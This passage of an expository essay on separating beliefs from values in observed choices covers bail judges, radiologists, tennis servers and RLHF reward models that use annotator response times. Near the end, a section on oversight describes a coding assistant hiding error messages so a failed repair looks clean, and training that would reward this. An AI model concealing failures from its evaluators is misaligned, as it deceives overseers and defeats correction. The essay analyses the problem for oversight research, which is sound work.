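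Some invented figures show why this helps. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 135 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 112 fail to appear, so she prevents 23 failures by jailing 100 more people. The researchers then remove from the lenient judge's 900 the 100 defendants whom the algorithm rates riskiest. If 45 of those 100 failed to appear, jailing them would have prevented almost twice as many failures as the strict judge did by jailing the same number. The comparison uses only observed outcomes, so it can't show what would happen if a court released people whom even the lenient judge jailed.

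In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, following the algorithm would have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. ("Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court.)

A judge might reply that she was pursuing some other goal, such as preventing violence or treating Black and white defendants more equally. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked the algorithm's effect on these goals too. They found that it reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could reduce racial disparities at the same time. These findings are a good answer to a judge who had one of those goals, but not to a judge who was thinking of the defendant's children.

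The result shows that an algorithm could do better by several standards the researchers could measure, but it is weaker evidence that any particular judge misjudged the risks. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) argues that the comparison supports the second conclusion only if all judges have the same values and equally good private information, and if their values don't depend on the defendant's characteristics.

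Pooling different judges' decisions can create the appearance of mistakes. Suppose one judge jails everyone whose risk of failing to appear is above 20%, and another jails everyone above 40%. Together they release some people with a risk of 35% and jail others with a risk of 25%. A single judge who did this would seem confused about risk, but these two rank defendants perfectly and disagree only about how much risk is acceptable.

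### Could any values explain the decisions?

The published version, Rambachan (2024), sets out a test for individual judges. A judge fails if no combination of values and private information could make her decisions the best possible ones for someone with accurate beliefs about risk.

Without further limits, no judge could fail the test. If her values may depend on everything in the file, an economist can explain each release by saying that she especially disliked jailing people of that kind. If there is no limit on how the defendants she jailed might have behaved if released, he can suppose that all of them would have failed to appear in court. So the test needs a list of the characteristics that may affect her values, and some limit on how the jailed defendants would have behaved. Everything else in the file may affect only her estimate of the risk.

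Suppose the list contains only race and age. Among defendants of the same race and age group, the judge should release those whose risk is below some threshold and jail those above it, as in Laidlaw and Russell's model of the emergency-room doctor. The economist doesn't know the threshold, but if the judge follows this rule, the defendants she releases must fail to appear at an average rate no higher than the threshold, and those she jails must have an average risk no lower. Private information doesn't change this, since she should apply the same threshold to the risk she estimates with that information.

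Because cases are randomly assigned, the results of lenient judges put an upper limit on how many of a stricter judge's jailed defendants would have failed to appear if released. Suppose a judge releases 80% of a group that looks low-risk on paper, and those who then fail to appear make up 8% of the whole group. The most lenient judges release 95% of similar defendants, and those who fail to appear make up 9% of the group. Even if the 5% they jail would all have failed to appear, the total would be at most 14%. The stricter judge's released defendants account for 8 of those 14 percentage points, so the 20% she jails can account for at most 6. Their risk of failing to appear is therefore at most 30% on average.

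Now suppose 45% of the people she releases from a high-risk group fail to appear. Her threshold would have to be at least 45% to justify releasing them and at most 30% to justify jailing the others. No threshold meets both conditions, so she fails the test.

In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013. They used an algorithm to sort defendants into ten levels of risk and tried several lists of what the judges might care about.

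| Characteristics that may affect a judge's values | Judges who fail | Judges who fail after a correction for chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction is needed because, at the usual 5% standard, about one of 25 faultless judges might fail by chance. In principle, a longer list should only make it easier to justify a judge's decisions. The figures in the last row are probably higher because the researchers sorted defendants into risk levels separately for each list, so the test compared different groups.

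Race may affect judges' values as well as their beliefs. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used the random assignment of judges to estimate the average risk of Black and white defendants in New York. They found that two-thirds of the gap in release rates came from judges treating Black and white defendants of equal risk differently. They also found evidence that this difference in treatment reflected both a dislike of releasing Black defendants and the use of race as a clue to risk.

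Rambachan finds that at least five of the 25 busiest New York judges make systematic prediction mistakes. The paper and news coverage such as Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* describe this as at least 20% of New York judges. Those 25 heard 43% of the cases in the main sample, but the sample included 265 judges, and the other 240 may be better or worse at predicting risk. New York also changed its bail rules substantially in 2019.

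The judges who failed did so mainly because they treated very safe and very risky defendants too much alike. All the largest violations involved people in the bottom two or top two of the ten risk levels, and every judge passed when the test covered only the six levels in between. Allowing judges' values to vary with defendants' race and age, Rambachan and Ludwig estimate that avoiding these mistakes would have been worth as much to the median failing judge as a 10-point cut in the share of released defendants who fail to appear.

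They call this underreaction to risk, which suggests that the judges had false beliefs. But a judge who knew the risks and decided some cases carelessly could also release some risky people and jail some safe ones. The prices that lean towards the middle in Enke and Graeber's experiments are equally hard to interpret. Rambachan measures how much harm the bad decisions do without assuming a cause, so false beliefs are a plausible explanation, but the test doesn't establish it.

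A judge can also pass with inaccurate beliefs. Like the doctor who doubled every risk, a judge who overestimates every defendant's risk will pass as long as she still ranks defendants correctly. This is one reason to treat the share of judges who failed as a minimum estimate of the share with inaccurate beliefs.

The result also depends on what the economist assumes judges are trying to prevent. If new arrests and missed court dates count equally, at least 64% of the 25 judges fail the test. If judges may give different weights to missed court dates, non-violent crimes and violent crimes, the minimum falls to 20%. Some of the judges who looked like poor predictors in the first analysis may have thought that some kinds of misconduct mattered more than others.

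Even the lower figure could be wrong if judges care about something the data don't record. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which judges may learn about in court. Suppose single parents miss more court dates because they can't find childcare, and judges are especially reluctant to jail them. The judges will knowingly release risky people for the sake of their children, and the test will count this as a mistake. The judges' reluctance would not matter if single parents were more likely to turn up, since releasing them would then look sensible both for the family and given the risk. A court could check for this problem by recording family circumstances for a few months and adding them to the list.

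Rambachan also considers what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed. If it decided only the cases at the extremes, where those judges made their mistakes, outcomes were at least as good as before and up to 20% better, measured by the worst case consistent with the data. If it decided all their cases, outcomes could be up to 25% worse. The result depends on how bad one considers it to jail someone who would have come back, so an analyst who can't measure a judge's values still has to choose some values before deciding whether to replace her.

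### Missed cases and false alarms

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) studied radiologists who use chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia. Some diagnose it far more often than others. A radiologist who diagnoses more pneumonia may be more afraid of missing it, or she may be worse at reading X-rays. Economists had usually assumed the first, treating the gap as a difference in values.

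A radiologist's missed cases become known when patients she sent home soon turn out to have pneumonia. Her false alarms are harder to count, because a healthy patient who is treated for pneumonia ends up well, just as a sick one would. But if patients are assigned to radiologists at random, each radiologist sees about the same share of people with pneumonia, and an observer who estimates that share can work out the false alarms by subtraction.

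Suppose three radiologists each see 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia. Dr Park diagnoses pneumonia in 227 patients and misses 16 who have it. She therefore correctly diagnoses the other 84, and her remaining 143 diagnoses are false alarms. The table gives invented figures for all three radiologists.

| | Diagnosed | Missed cases | False alarms | Skill | Badness of a miss compared with a false alarm |
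|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Park | 227 | 16 | 143 | 2 | 9 times |
| Dr Quinn | 122 | 33 | 55 | 2 | 3 times |
| Dr Reyes | 347 | 31 | 278 | 1 | 9 times |

Park and Quinn could be equally good at reading X-rays. Park misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms, as happens when someone diagnoses on weaker evidence. Reyes misses about as many cases as Quinn but raises five times as many false alarms. However she weighs missed cases against false alarms, she would do better if she could read X-rays as well as Quinn does.

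The last two columns come from a textbook model of detection, simpler than the one in the study. Each X-ray gives the radiologist an impression of how ill the patient looks. Impressions of sick patients and of healthy patients both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and skill is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. An observer can calculate it as

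skill = z(share of sick patients diagnosed) − z(share of healthy patients diagnosed),

where z converts a share into standard deviations above or below the middle of a normal distribution. Park diagnoses 84% of her sick patients and 16% of her healthy ones, so her skill is 1 − (−1) = 2. Reyes diagnoses 69% and 31%, so hers is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.

An observer can tell how a radiologist weighs a miss against a false alarm by looking at a patient exactly on her borderline, where diagnosing and not diagnosing seem equally good to her. Park's borderline is halfway between the two averages, where a sick patient and a healthy one are equally likely to give the same impression. Since healthy patients are nine times as common, the odds are nine to one that a borderline patient is healthy. Park is indifferent at those odds only if a miss is nine times as bad for her as a false alarm. Quinn waits for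 an impression that a sick patient is three times as likely to give as a healthy one. That lowers the odds to three to one, so a miss is three times as bad for her as a false alarm.

Reyes has the same values as Park but diagnoses 50% more patients. She is worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones, and because she fears a miss more than a false alarm, she compensates by diagnosing more people. An observer who assumed she was as skilled as Park would conclude from her 347 diagnoses that she considered a miss 21 times as bad as a false alarm. He could discover his mistake by counting her missed cases, since a radiologist with those values and Park's skill would have missed only eight.

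Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found the same pattern in real hospitals. Radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia tended to miss more of it, which couldn't happen if they differed only in how much they feared missing it. The researchers estimated that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnosis decisions. In their model, radiologists differ only in skill and preferences, so about 61% of the variation would remain if everyone were equally skilled. The radiologists generally regarded a miss as worse than a false alarm, so the less skilled ones had reason to diagnose more people, as Reyes did.

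These estimates would be wrong if patients didn't reach radiologists at random. If Reyes's hospital sent her the sickest patients, so that 200 of her 1,000 had pneumonia, the same numbers of diagnoses and misses would imply a skill of 1.8, nearly as high as Park's. Missed cases also go uncounted if the patients recover at home or go to another hospital.

The method separates a radiologist's skill from the borderline she uses, but even with perfect data it cannot show how much of that borderline comes from her beliefs and how much from her values. Suppose a fourth radiologist is as skilled as Park but wrongly believes that 25% of her patients have pneumonia, which would make healthy patients only three times as common as sick ones. If she considers a miss three times as bad as a false alarm, she will use Park's borderline and produce exactly Park's figures. What Chan, Gentzkow and Yu call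 preferences could therefore partly reflect mistaken beliefs about how common pneumonia is. An observer could check for this by asking radiologists how many of their patients they expect to have it.

### Testing for heart attacks

A doctor must also decide whether to look for a disease. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* attributes differences in doctors' use of scans partly to how much their patients stand to benefit and partly to how inclined each doctor is to test any given patient. This inclination is ambiguous in the same way as a radiologist's borderline. A doctor may test more than her colleagues because she is more afraid of missing something, or because she thinks disease is more common than it is.

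Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, looked at which patients doctors tested for heart attack. They trained an algorithm to predict each patient's risk from information available at the time, then compared its predictions with the doctors' decisions and with what happened to the patients. Doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and who gained nothing from the test. They also left predictably high-risk patients untested, some of whom later had serious heart problems or died.

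Fear of missing a heart attack could explain the unnecessary tests, and concern about cost or side effects could explain the missing ones. But if two patients would benefit equally from treatment, no way of weighing the two mistakes justifies testing the one with a 1% risk and sending home the one with a 10% risk. A doctor who does this has ranked the patients in the wrong order, like a judge who fails Rambachan's test.

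The selective labels problem is less severe here than in the bail studies, because a patient who goes home untested can still return to hospital with a heart attack, whereas a defendant in jail has no chance to miss court. But the doctor may have had information that wasn't in the algorithm's data. Perhaps the high-risk patient was too frail for surgery, so no test result would have changed her treatment.

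To check this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the fact that doctors test more patients on some hospital shifts than on others, and that patients don't choose their shift on that basis. High-risk patients who arrived during shifts with more testing did better afterwards. They should have gained little if doctors had good reasons for leaving such patients untested. This is strong evidence that doctors failed to test people they should have tested, provided that the doctors who tested more didn't also give better care in other ways.

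Mullainathan and Obermeyer also found some evidence that doctors used too simple a picture of risk and paid too much attention to symptoms that people associate with heart attacks, such as chest pain. This points to beliefs as the cause, because a doctor who merely disliked missing heart attacks would have no reason to care more about those that begin with chest pain.

### When the goal is known

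We can be much surer of what a professional tennis player wants when he serves. Anderson and colleagues (2025) use this in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, the study of servers' beliefs that Rawat and Rust cite. They reason that a server who prefers one serve to another must think it gives him a better chance of winning the game.

Suppose that at a certain score a player serves to the receiver's left 73% of the time and to the right otherwise. If he follows the Boltzmann model with a β of 0.2 per percentage point, he must believe that serving left makes him 5 points more likely to win the game. If match records show that serving right would have made him 2 points more likely to win, he has misjudged his own serve. An error in β would change the 5-point estimate but not the conclusion that he favours the wrong side. The same reasoning wouldn't work for a judge who released risky defendants,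 because she might have had some other reason for doing so.

A server also has to stay unpredictable. If he always serves to his better side, the receiver will wait for him there and he will lose the advantage. Game theory therefore predicts that when both players choose well, every direction the server uses gives him the same chance of winning. Anderson and colleagues tested this prediction on the serves of leading professionals and rejected it. They calculated that most of these players could have won more of their service games by changing where they served, which is remarkable given their years of practice, the large sums at stake and the immediate feedback on every point.

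The conclusion depends on the observer knowing each serve's real chance of success. The observer estimates that chance from many points, but the player may have noticed that today's receiver is standing too far to one side. A serve that looks like a mistake in the records may be a good decision based on better information, just as a judge may learn something in the courtroom that isn't in the records.

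A tennis player may also want things other than winning the game. If he is losing a set 5–0, he may save his energy for the next one. If his shoulder is sore, he may avoid the serve that hurts most. An observer who is certain that the player cares only about winning will conclude that the player thinks the serve doesn't work.

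## Human feedback used to train AI systems

An observer can assume that a tennis player wants to win, which helps the observer work out what the player believes. Developers of AI systems instead ask people to judge a system's answers to learn what people value, often knowing little about what those people believed or how carefully they examined the answers.

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers. They adjust the network to make the annotators' choices as likely as possible under the Boltzmann model, with β set to 1 and each answer's score as its value. Machine-learning researchers call this the Bradley–Terry model. The developers then train the AI system to give answers that score highly.

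### What an even vote can mean

Suppose 100 annotators compare answers A and B, and 50 choose each. The reward model will give A and B the same score, which is correct if they are equally good. But the annotators may also split evenly because A contains a false claim that few of them can check, so most are guessing. Or half may want short answers and the other half detailed ones, in which case every annotator has a clear preference but the equal scores reflect neither preference.

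The developers could ask the same annotators again after they have forgotten their first choices. Those who were guessing, or who found the answers equally good, would repeat their choice only about half the time, while those who want short answers would nearly always repeat theirs. The developers could also tell everyone which claims are true. That should change the vote if the annotators were guessing, but not if they found the answers equally good.

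Consistent answers don't prove that annotators disagree about values. If half of them firmly believe a false claim, the vote will split evenly and each will make the same choice when asked again, just as they would if they wanted different things. Only correcting the claim would show that they disagreed about a fact.

Developers seldom have the data for such tests. *ResponseRank* points out that in large projects each comparison typically gets a single label. Several research groups have therefore tried to get more information from each choice by recording how long it took.

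### Adding response time

When people nearly always choose the same way, their choices reveal little about how strong their preferences are. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip most of the products it recommends. A customer who skips a product at once probably dislikes it more than one who hesitates first.

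In the drift-diffusion model with a boundary of 1, someone with a drift of 2 picks her preferred option 98% of the time, and someone with a drift of 3 picks hers 99.8% of the time. Telling them apart would take hundreds of choices but far fewer decision times, because the person with the weaker preference takes 45% longer to decide on average.

Li and colleagues estimate the ratio v/b for many pairs of options and use linear regression to work out what the person values. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to three sets of real choices and response times, including those of 42 people choosing between gambles over foods. Each fitted model then served as a simulated person, and a program had to find that person's favourite option within a limited total time. In all three cases, the program made fewer mistakes when it used response times as well as choices. But it learned from simulated response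 times, so the test doesn't show what happens when people don't behave as the model predicts.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) extend the idea to neural network reward models in *Preference Learning with Response Time*. They prove that for linear rewards, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their method's error grows much more slowly.

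Sawarni and colleagues' method needs an estimate of the average time people spend on each pair. In a simpler method, overestimating that time by 10% would make the estimated difference in reward 9% too low. Sawarni and colleagues add a correction based on a rough first guess at the reward, so the final error is roughly the product of the errors in the time estimate and the first guess. If both are 10% too high, the final estimate is off by about 1%.

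The researchers tested this on a public collection of about 500,000 computer-generated images. An existing model's scores stood in for people's true preferences, and the researchers simulated both the choices and the times. Their method estimated the scores more accurately than using choices alone did, and it picked better images. The correction protects against errors in estimating the average time, but not against real people being slow for some other reason.

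Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used recorded response times directly. Using the same 42 people's food choices, they trained a small language model to predict a person's next choice from a few earlier ones. Given 16 examples from people not seen in training, the model predicted correctly 70.5% of the time with response times and 63.1% without them. With four examples, the figures were 60.5% and 58.1%.

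These results are better evidence than a simulation, although the researchers also gave the model each person's own ratings of the foods. Sun and colleagues go too far when they say that this kind of adaptation is impossible from choices alone, even with unlimited data. Their proof is about a simplified network that can decode a person's choices only in a fixed linear way. In their own model of choice, enough choices would determine what the person values, so the limitation comes from the network rather than the data.

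### Real annotators reading real answers

*ResponseRank* is the only one of these projects to use the time annotators took to compare an AI system's written answers. It treats faster choices as signs of stronger preferences, without assuming a particular formula linking time to strength. If an annotator chose A over B in 20 seconds and C over D in 50, it trains the reward model to score A and B further apart than C and D. It compares times only within groups of similar cases, so that a fast reader's times are never compared with a slow reader's.

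In simulations in which groups of annotators worked at different speeds, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data to match training on choices alone. When drift-diffusion models generated the choices and times, the method predicted 77.7% of new choices correctly, compared with 76.3% for training on choices alone. A version that compared times across groups, ignoring their differences in speed, predicted 69.9% correctly, which was worse than not using the times at all.

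The real data came from MultiPref, a set of 10,461 pairs of answers. Two people with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair and said whether their preference was slight or clear. The researchers trained reward models on one of the four choices for each pair, each time adding a different clue to how strong the preference was. They grouped response times by annotator and by text length. *ResponseRank* also suggests grouping them by labelling session, which could allow for fatigue, but does not test this. The table shows the average scores on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models.

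| Clue to the strength of each preference | Score |
|---|---|
| None (choices alone) | 52.6% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| The annotator's own "slight" or "clear" | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Response times were no more useful than random numbers, and both made the reward model worse. The improvement from asking annotators how strong their preference was could easily be due to chance. Agreement among annotators helped, but it required four people to judge each pair. The benefit also depended on the method, since adding agreement to ordinary training raised the score by only half a point, an unreliable gain.

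Annotators took longer over longer texts. For a typical annotator, time had a correlation of 0.47 with length but only −0.08 with agreement, or −0.05 among texts of similar length. The recorded times also included explaining choices and filling in other ratings, and *ResponseRank* suggests this may have hidden a real link between time and strength of preference.

Agreement is an imperfect standard for judging response times, because four people who all slightly prefer A will agree, while four people with strong but opposite tastes will disagree however quickly each decides. The weak correlations may therefore understate how much an annotator's speed reveals about her own preference. The poor score on the separate test is harder to explain this way. A simpler task that recorded only the time up to the choice might do better, but nobody has yet shown this for written answers.

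### Slow answers to serious questions

All these methods treat a slow choice as a sign of a weak preference. But a choice may also be slow because the texts are long, the question is hard or the stakes are high. Suppose an annotator compares two answers about a child's medicine, one of which gives ten times the right dose. She spends six minutes looking up the correct dose before she chooses. She then takes 20 seconds to choose a friendly answer over a stiff one on another subject. Under these methods, her preference for the correct dose would count as the weaker of the two.

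A method that relies on decision time will indicate that she cares more about tone than about the dose. If it values the difference in tone at 2 points and the difference in dose at 1, the reward model will score a friendly answer with the wrong dose above a stiff answer with the right one. A system trained on those scores would learn to prioritize a friendly tone over a correct dose, which is dangerous.

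The rater may have slowed down because the question turned on an obscure fact or because she feared harming a child, but methods that use v/b will treat the delay as near-indifference in either case. Psychologists once made a similar mistake when they took fast choices for instincts.

Grouping by annotator and length would not prevent this, because the same person made both choices and the texts may have been equally long. *ResponseRank* allows any grouping, so developers could also separate medical questions from the rest. But a comparison alone in its group contributes only the choice. In MultiPref, this happened to 14% of comparisons when text length was divided into eight bands, and to 42% when it was divided into 32. Developers would also have to guess in advance which questions an annotator takes seriously, which is part of what the reward model is supposed to learn from her.

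### Annotators who want different things

Most reward models assume that all annotators want the same thing. Suppose that 70% of them mildly prefer A, with a drift of 0.5, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a drift of 2. If everyone has a boundary of 1, A wins 52% of the votes, and the reward model scores A slightly higher. Yet the average preference is for B, with a drift of 0.25, because those who prefer B care four times as much.

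*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues showing that this problem is general. When annotators differ in ways the developer can't see, standard training ranks answers by how often they would win votes, regardless of their average value to people. In 2025, Gölz and colleagues showed that the possible loss grows as people choose more consistently, because consistent choices reveal less about how strongly anyone feels.

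Simply pooling the response times doesn't solve the problem. In 2025, Echenique and colleagues used the ratio of the average choice to the average time for one person's choices. In the example, the same ratio calculated across people still favours A by about 0.04, because those who prefer A take almost twice as long to decide and so have more influence on it.

The 2026 method multiplies each choice by a weight that depends on how long it took, then averages the results. With a boundary of 1, the formula gives these weights:

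| Time taken | Weight of the choice |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

With enough data, the average equals the average preference, here 0.25 in favour of B, even if each annotator makes only one anonymous choice. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 98 people's choices between up to $9.50 today and $10 later. They pooled the choices without names to estimate how people on average weighed money against delay. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the method scored 0.998, while choices alone levelled off at about 0.994. The improvement is small because choices alone already did very well, and the participants had no long texts to read.

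The proof requires everyone to be equally cautious, which Echenique and colleagues acknowledge may not be true of real annotators. When Li and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to the 42 people choosing foods, the widest boundary was more than three times as wide as the narrowest.

Differences in caution between annotators could seriously distort the result, because the method estimates the shared boundary from the fastest choices. Suppose half the annotators have a boundary of 0.5 and the others a boundary of 1. With enough data, the estimate will settle at 0.5. By my calculation from the formula for the weights, a more cautious annotator's mild preference would then count for only about a tenth of what it should.

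 The people who take the most care over their answers would have the least influence on the reward model.

Using speed to compare annotators also gives them a reason to hurry. If they learned that quick choices count for more, they could gain more influence by clicking sooner.

### Evaluators who cannot see everything

An annotator may also have to judge work she sees only in part. Suppose a coding assistant tries to repair a program, and she sees only the log the program prints afterwards. She prefers a clean log to one full of errors, but a clean log may mean either that the assistant repaired the program or that it failed and hid the error messages. A developer who assumes she can see everything will infer that she likes a hidden failure as much as a successful repair, and his training will reward the assistant as much for hiding errors as for fixing them.

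He can do better by modelling what she believes. Suppose she thinks that 90% of clean logs come from real repairs. Let S be the value she puts on a repair and H the value she puts on a hidden failure, with a visible failure counting as zero. A clean log is then worth

0.9 × S + 0.1 × H

to her. If her choices show that this equals 8, she may value a repair at 9 and a hidden failure at −1, or a repair at 10 and a hidden failure at −10. In the second case she minds being deceived ten times as much, but she will make the same choices between logs in both. The developer knows exactly what she believes and still can't tell which is true.

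*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) calls what remains unknown in such cases the ambiguity. This ambiguity depends on how much the feedback reveals about the person's values, given the developer's model of her beliefs. The analysis assumes that this model covers her real beliefs and her values are a weighted sum of features of what happened.

The choice of features can settle the question by assumption. If the only feature is whether the program works, a hidden failure must be worth zero, like a visible one, and a repair must be worth 8.9. Adding a feature for hidden errors makes the answer ambiguous again. A wrong model of her beliefs can also give the wrong value for a repair. If she thinks only half of clean logs are accurate, and cares only about whether the program works, a repair is worth 16 to her, but a developer who assumes she thinks 90% are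 accurate will still calculate 8.9.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* suggests using knowledge of typical human values to choose among the remaining possibilities. For example, a developer could reasonably assume that most people dislike being deceived. He could also run the repaired program in front of her for some of the comparisons, so she can judge a real repair against a hidden failure directly. Bootstrapped return would not help here because it allows for false beliefs about what happens after a clip, whereas she is uncertain about what has already happened.

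Using response times could make the problem worse. An annotator who suspects that a clean log omits errors may study it for a long time before accepting it. A method that treats her delay as a sign of weak preference will estimate that she hardly cares whether the program works.

### Recording more than the choice

Developers could instead record what an annotator looked at while deciding. In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 30 people choose between mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker measured how long they looked at each feature. Their model treats a slow choice as a sign that two contracts are close in value, and a long look at a feature as a sign that it matters. They report that using both kinds of data brought the model closer to people's actual preferences.

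A long gaze is as ambiguous as a long response time, though. Someone may study the price because she cares about money or because the tariff is confusing. The model also assumes that her response time and gaze are independent given her preferences. A confusing tariff would lengthen both, and the model's estimates would wrongly indicate that the contracts are close in value and that price is important to her.

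Annotators' reasons may be more useful than their eye movements. In MultiPref, annotators also judged separately which answer was more helpful, more truthful and less harmful. If two annotators choose different answers but agree on all three judgements, they probably weigh the qualities differently, which is a disagreement about values. If they disagree about which answer is more truthful, at least one of them may be wrong about a fact, and a fact-checker could settle the disagreement. *ResponseRank* did not use these judgements, so its results don't show how often either kind of disagreement occurs.

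An annotator who has already chosen an answer may rate it as more truthful to justify her choice. Developers who want to use the ratings to separate beliefs from values should therefore ask her how truthful the answers are before asking which one she prefers.
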